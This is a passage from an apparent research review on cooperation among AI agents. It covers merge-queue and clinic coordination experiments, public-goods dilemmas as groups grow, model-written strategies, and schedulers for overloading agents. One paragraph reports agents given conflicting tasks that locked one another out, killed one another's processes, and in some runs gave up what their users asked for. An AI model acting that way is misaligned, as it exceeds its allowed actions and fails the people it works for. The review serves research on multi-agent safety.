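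In the merge queue task, four users each wanted a code change merged before a release, but there wasn't time to test them all. Teams rarely merged the most valuable changes first. Opus 5 agents did so, whether or not they had a leader, once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told to drop the last change.

The clinic had 17 to 52 agents, one per caller. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead, and Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or advice. In half of the scenarios, information was scattered across several calls. Even in those scenarios, 57 per cent of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed had an agent that already knew every relevant fact when it last acted. In matched runs where all agents could read the same patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81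 per cent of the time without direct messages and 70 per cent with them.

The best fix for the clinic was firm instructions to book a same-day visit, use facts learned from other callers, and finish booking before ending the call. The researchers gave these instructions only to the teams, so a coordinator might have improved with them too.

Group orders failed mostly because the agent placing the order checked out before it had read the requests sent to it. It was sent a user's request, such as wanting only a side dish, in 94 to 99 per cent of completed runs, but the request had entered its working context before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs without any change, 46 per cent of the Opus 5 runs and 30 per cent of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded. Letting only a leader check out made almost no difference, but blocking checkout until the agent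 had read its messages raised the success rates to 73 and 62 per cent. Notes on each item and confirmation from its owner brought them to the levels in the table.

### Telling the three failures apart

Replacing a coordinator with a team changes several things at once. More agents make decisions, each knows less, and each serves a different user. An experiment can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

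| Comparison | What a drop in performance indicates |
|---|---|
| One agent with every request → a team in which every agent knows every request and all have one common goal | Failure to coordinate actions |
| That team → the same team, but each agent knows only one request | Failure to share information |
| The second team → the same team, but each agent serves only its own user | Failure of motive |
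| A team trained on difference rewards → the same team trained on a shared reward | Failure of credit |

The last comparison applies only to agents that train on the task. The agents in *Worse Together*, the zero-cost experiment and Anthropic's groups didn't train on their tasks, so poor credit assignment there can't explain their results. Another way to test motive is to let software take over one side of an exchange, as Yadav and colleagues did, provided the software makes no more requests than the agents would.

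Some existing results fit the table. Anthropic's groups of four agents had a common goal but still did far worse than one agent with all the facts, which suggests that they failed to share information. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents gave way once they knew the order of priority, even though they still served separate users, so they had lacked a common ranking more than the willingness to yield.

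Conflicts are harder to repair when agents have incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock one another out and kill one another's processes. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for.

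## Whether large-group public-goods dilemmas apply to AI agents

Many of the experiments described so far used ten agents or fewer, but a popular online service may have to deal with thousands of assistants at once. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest." As Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues summarise his reasoning in *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), one member's contribution to a large group is so small that the others hardly notice it, so contributing isn't rational even for an altruist.

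### What stays fixed as a group grows

In the public goods game, Olson's claim holds or fails depending on how the multiplication factor k changes with group size. The table compares a game in which k stays at 2 with one in which the per-head return stays at 0.5:

| Agents | Per-head return if k = 2 | q* if k = 2 | k if the per-head return is 0.5 | q* if the per-head return is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
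| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 8 | 0.067 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 32 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 128 | 0.004 |

With k = 2, a contribution brings the same total benefit however many agents share it. As the group grows, the critical ratio q* rises at first but never passes 0.5, because in a very large group it is close to 1/k. With a fixed per-head return, each new member gains as much from a contribution as existing members do, so the total benefit grows with the group and q* falls towards zero.

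Resources that agents use up resemble the first case. If an assistant holds back one request, it frees one place in the queue, which only one other assistant can take, whether 4 or 64 are waiting. Information resembles the second case. When one firm's agent finds a fault in a shared software library, repairing it benefits every firm that uses the library, and additional users don't reduce that benefit. The flaws that Anthropic's 45 agents found in 15 software projects are a real example.

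The dilemma remains when the per-head return is fixed at 0.5. An agent loses half of each unit it contributes, so an independent learner would stop contributing. But in a large group, very little altruism, patience or assortment would make contributing worthwhile.

Many goods lie between these two cases. The first few careful checks of a library find most of the faults, and later checks mostly find the same ones. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, tested people in a game where early contributions brought larger benefits than later ones. Groups of intermediate size cooperated more than smaller or larger ones. Altruism may not help much with such goods. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, modelled people who give to charity because they want the cause to be well funded, and found that the fraction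 who give shrinks to zero as the population grows. Agents that care only about whether the library is safe might likewise leave the checking to others.

Olson's point about contributions going unnoticed is separate from q*. With k = 2, one missing contribution lowers each other member's payoff by 0.5 in a group of 4 and by 0.03 in a group of 64. This effect keeps shrinking as the group grows, long after q* has levelled off. If members can see only this effect, those in larger groups must be more patient to deter free-riders.

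### Experiments with people

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) separated the effect of group size from that of the per-head return by varying both, using groups of 4 and 10. Larger groups free-rode more only when their size also lowered the per-head return. When the return stayed the same, groups of 10 contributed, if anything, slightly more than groups of 4.

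Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the test from groups of up to ten people to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students. In most experiments, a round lasted several days and students earned up to three points towards their course grade instead of money. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. Groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10.

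Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) note in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* that this advantage appeared at a per-head return of 0.3 but not at 0.75. The critical ratio may explain this. At 0.3, it falls from 0.78 in a group of 4 to 0.02 in a group of 100, whereas at 0.75 it is already 0.11 in a group of 4. The larger groups also had far more to gain, because a return of 0.3 multiplies contributions by 1.2 in a group of 4 and by 30 in a group of 100.

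Isaac and colleagues also tested groups of 40 with a return of 0.03, so k was again 1.2. Contributions started lower and fell much faster than at the higher returns. In the one such group that played for cash, contributions reached zero in the last round.

Weimann and colleagues tested Olson's claim in large groups with tiny per-head returns, where it should be most accurate. They connected laboratories at four German universities so that groups of 60 or 100 could play for ten rounds, with a return of 0.02 or 0.04. Groups of eight, which played with a return of 0.25 for comparison, contributed about 40 per cent of their money in the first round and 13 to 15 per cent in the last. Weimann and colleagues concluded that the large groups provided the good in much the same way. At a given return, groups of 100 contributed more than groups of 60, and lowering the return from 0.04 to 0.02 reduced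 contributions sharply. Both results are consistent with the critical ratio, which falls when either the group or the return grows and the other stays the same.

Pereda and colleagues compared one group of 100 people with one of 1,000. Each unit contributed returned 0.1 to every member of the smaller group and 0.01 to every member of the larger one, so the total return per unit, k, was 10 in both. Participants made one decision a day for two weeks, and the two groups' average contributions were indistinguishable. How the researchers reported the others' behaviour mattered more. In other groups of 100, people who saw how many players had given each amount, but not the average, split into those who gave everything and those who gave nothing.

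Two further experiments changed the number of players while keeping q* the same. In one part of *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015), a person could give up 10 cents to provide 30 cents, which the other players shared. Fewer people gave up the money with eleven players than with two. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025), groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 played repeated games that ended at random after 60 seconds on average. In the basic version, a player who cooperated gave up 4 points and brought the others 8 in total, so grim trigger required the same patience at every group size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew.

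Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about whether the others will cooperate. If each partner has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the risk of meeting at least one defector rises from 10 per cent with one partner to 57 per cent with eight.

The table compares these results. The values of q* follow from the payoffs in each experiment:

| Experiment | Players | Change in q* | Effect of a larger group |
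|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and colleagues, return of 0.3 | 4 to 100 | 0.78 to 0.02 | More contributions |
| Barcelo and Capraro, return of 0.5 | 4 to 40 | 0.33 to 0.03 | More contributions |
| Pereda and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 | 0.09 to 0.10 | None |
| Weimann and colleagues | 8 to 60 or 100 | 0.43 to between 0.24 and 0.83 | Broadly similar pattern |
| Barcelo and Capraro, fixed total benefit | 2 to 11 | 0.33 throughout | Less cooperation |
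| Martínez-Martínez and Normann, basic version | 2 to 9 | 0.50 throughout | Less cooperation |

Adding players may reduce cooperation as groups grow from two to about ten, while beyond that, size may matter mainly through q*. This reading fits all six rows, but it remains a conjecture because the experiments also differ in whether people played once or repeatedly and whether they knew when the game would end.

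These results may not carry over to AI agents. People start by giving strangers almost half of what they have, which narrow self-interest can't explain. In the *CoopEval* experiments, most language models told to maximise their own points contributed almost nothing from the start, even in groups of three. It is also unclear how much models respond to the return. In Huynh and colleagues' three-player game, models contributed more when k was higher, but their paper cites another study in which contributions could stay the same even when the public good returned nothing.

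### Hundreds of strategies written by language models

The study by Willis and colleagues that introduced the shared online service example is the most direct test of large groups of AI agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then translated them into programs. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

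The programs played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods.** This is the usual game, with k = 2.
- **Collective risk.** Each agent keeps or gives up one unit. If at least half give theirs up, everyone receives 2.
- **Common pool.** Each agent in a group of n takes either 1/(2n) or 1/n of the stock. A full stock recovers completely if everyone takes the smaller share, and disappears for good if everyone takes the larger one.

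The agents saw only how many of the others had cooperated, and they couldn't communicate or punish anyone.

To compare the programs' behaviour, the researchers ran each one against all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, Claude's collective programs cooperated in 68 per cent of these histories, GPT's in 67 per cent and Gemini's in 39 per cent. Selfish programs cooperated in 8 to 14 per cent.

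The researchers also mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective programs fell to around 40 per cent, while Gemini's did fairly well even with no collective programs. In the common pool game, groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's collective programs did well at every size. Gemini's all-collective groups did well with 4 agents but achieved only half of the possible welfare with 64, a problem that testing only small groups would not have revealed.

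In the copying simulation with 512 users, described earlier, every user's agent played four games per generation in random groups of either 4 or 64. The researchers ran 2,000 generations, repeated each simulation 100 times and averaged the final 100 generations. They measured welfare on a scale from the lowest possible group total (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent):

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
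|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, welfare on this scale equals the share of units that agents contribute, so agents in groups of 64 contributed almost nothing. In the collective-risk game, the 23 per cent is slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 scores if nobody contributes. A group can score below 24 per cent because it does worst when it falls one contributor short of the number needed, since the others then give up their units and gain nothing.

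Larger groups also did worse than smaller ones when the researchers made users more or less sensitive to differences in earnings. Welfare in the public goods game fell from 71 per cent in groups of 4 to 19 per cent in groups of 64 with less sensitive users, and from 49 to 1 per cent with more sensitive users.

The attitude a user chose did not reliably predict how the agents behaved. In the four-player common pool game with more sensitive users, 87 per cent of users ended up with selfish Gemini programs, yet welfare was 94 per cent.

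### Why the groups of 64 did worse

Willis and colleagues kept k at 2 in the public goods game, so the per-head return fell from 0.5 in groups of 4 to 0.03 in groups of 64. Similarly, in their common pool, an agent that takes the larger share from a full stock gains 2 units and reduces the group's stock next round by about 2.5 units with 4 agents, or 2 units with 64. The total loss is roughly the same, but more agents share it. In the collective-risk game, an agent's contribution matters only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short. If each of the others contributes with probability one half, this happens 38 per cent of the time with 4 agents and 10 per cent with 64.

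In all three games, each agent therefore matters less as the group grows. The study doesn't test a good whose benefit to each user stays the same as more users share it. With such a good and a per-head return of 0.5, full cooperation in a group of 64 would give each agent 32 units per round instead of 2.

The smaller per-head return is only part of the explanation, because many of these programs respond to what the others do. If every program had either always contributed or always defected, copying would have spread defection in groups of 4 too, since defectors earn more there as well. Willis and colleagues published the most typical program of each kind. GPT's selfish one keeps its unit for the first two rounds. It starts contributing in the third only if at least half of the others contributed in both earlier rounds and the number of contributors didn't fall from the first to the second.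 If fewer than half of the others contribute in two consecutive rounds, it defects for the rest of the game. A group of 64 copies of this program would therefore never contribute.

Claude's typical collective program contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half of the others do. GPT's selfish program can start contributing in the third round if most agents in the group run this collective program, but it never does if those agents are a minority. If 40 per cent of users run collective programs, at least half of an agent's partners are collective 35 per cent of the time in groups of 4, but only 5 per cent of the time in groups of 64. One more collective agent can also lead the others to cooperate in a small group, which can earn it more than defecting would, but it almost never has that influence in a large group.

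Willis and colleagues give the related explanation that small groups more often consist entirely of collective agents and then earn more than other groups. But lucky groupings can't account for much of the result. Playing more games averages out this luck, yet welfare in the four-player public goods game was still 63 per cent when each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4.

The study shows what can happen when agents have few ways to protect cooperation. The researchers told the models that the other players came from different AI systems and shared no norms with them. The agents couldn't identify a defector, change partners or sign a contract. The researchers ran the models at low reasoning effort to limit costs. They also assumed that users cared only about payoffs and could switch assistants freely. They describe their results as indications of risk, not predictions.

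### Counting principals instead of agents

The dilemma depends on how many principals make separate decisions, and there may be far fewer principals than agents. Suppose 1,000 agents share a resource with k = 2. If each works for a different user, a user gets back 0.002 units for every unit their agent contributes. If four firms own 250 agents each, a firm gets back half a unit, as in the four-agent game. If one company owns all 1,000, it gets back 2 units, so it gains by making them contribute. The agents may still fail to coordinate, but their owner can give them a common rule without anyone else's consent.

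The large-group dilemma is most serious where many principals act separately, nobody can refuse access, and users are anonymous or can easily return under a new name. Changing even one of these conditions can make it less serious. Lasting identities allow penalties to target specific users, and control over access allows free riders to be excluded. Agents of many principals can also cooperate under a binding contract if someone can verify and enforce it.

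Reid and colleagues similarly group multi-agent systems into three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, for instance on a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. When Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately. Most either ran agents internally, where people or tests could check the output, or gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits. On this evidence, many current systems don't face the large-group dilemma. Consumers' personal agents could change that, because the people who run them don't need approval from an employer's risk or compliance department.

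### A scheduler and a crowd of crawlers

The 11 coding agents that overloaded a shared connection in April 2026 had a single owner, so the remedy was technical. Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the model provider. It limits how many requests are in progress at once, raising the limit slowly while responses are fast and halving it after an error or when responses become slow. It also gives each agent a token budget and stops any agent that uses it up. The agents need no changes and may not detect the scheduler, since a delayed request just takes longer.

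With HiveMind, no more than 18 per cent of agents failed on the simulated server where most uncoordinated agents in groups of ten or more had failed. In a simulation of the original incident, 82 per cent of agents failed with only a limit on simultaneous requests, compared with 73 per cent with no scheduler. Automatically retrying failed requests helped most, because the simulated agents gave up after the first error they couldn't recover from. Part of the original problem was therefore fragile software, which better scheduling or more cautious agents would only partly fix.

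All of the agents' requests pass through HiveMind, so it works even if the agents aren't willing to hold back. If 11 rival users each ran a copy on their own computer, each could switch it off. A user who did so would get faster service while the others slowed down, and the dilemma would return. For rival users, the scheduler has to run where nobody can bypass it, such as at the provider.

The crawlers that overloaded small code-hosting sites shared no such scheduler. Willis and colleagues cite a March 2025 notice from one of these sites, SourceHut, about the continuing disruption. The crawlers' combined traffic resembled an attack meant to knock a site offline. Each operator gets all the text its crawler downloads but bears only part of the damage. An operator that slows down may simply leave more capacity for its competitors.

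A public site also can't easily exclude crawlers without shutting out some of its readers. It could require accounts or limit each visitor's downloads, but this takes work, inconveniences people and fails if a crawler can pose as many visitors. The site's owner and readers bear much of the damage but aren't players in the crawlers' game, so even an agreement among the crawlers might not protect the site. The crawlers could agree to split its capacity and leave little for readers.

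### A race to the bottom, or agents that are easier to govern

Willis and colleagues conclude that copying high earners will by itself tend to drive large populations towards poor outcomes. This can happen even if no user wants it, because a user may choose an assistant that finishes work sooner without knowing that it does so by crowding out others. Developers then have a reason to make their assistants more aggressive. A developer that adds restraint to its default instructions can change the behaviour of all its agents at once, but it may lose users to a developer that doesn't.

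AI agents may also be easier to govern than people. Software can easily record what each agent does, however many there are. Agents can commit themselves through deposits and contracts that a program enforces immediately. Willis and colleagues point out that a developer can read and test a fixed strategy before using it, and reject a dangerous one. Nobody can inspect a person's intentions in this way. Many agents share a model, so correcting one fault can improve thousands of them.

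These advantages have limits. Someone still has to act on the logs and enforce the contracts, and an agent that decides each action as it goes has no fixed strategy to inspect. A user could also show an inspector one program and run another.

Reid and colleagues find that some methods of governing organisations, such as limiting permissions, separating duties and keeping audit trails, carry over to agents, but others fail. Agents can act faster than people can intervene. If thousands of agents share a design, one flaw can make them all fail in the same way. Dismissal and legal liability don't deter an agent that exists only briefly, so a person or organisation has to answer for what it does.

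The two sides partly have different settings in mind. A provider that issues keys and controls its own servers can ration access today, although it still has to decide what fair use is. Open websites have no such control, so agents there may face pressure to copy aggressive ones before anyone builds the means to restrain them. Experiments could also narrow the disagreement, but none of the language-model experiments described so far varied group size while holding the per-head return fixed. Such a test could start from Willis and colleagues' simulation. Adding individual records and penalties one at a time would show which of them a group of 64 needs to sustain cooperation.
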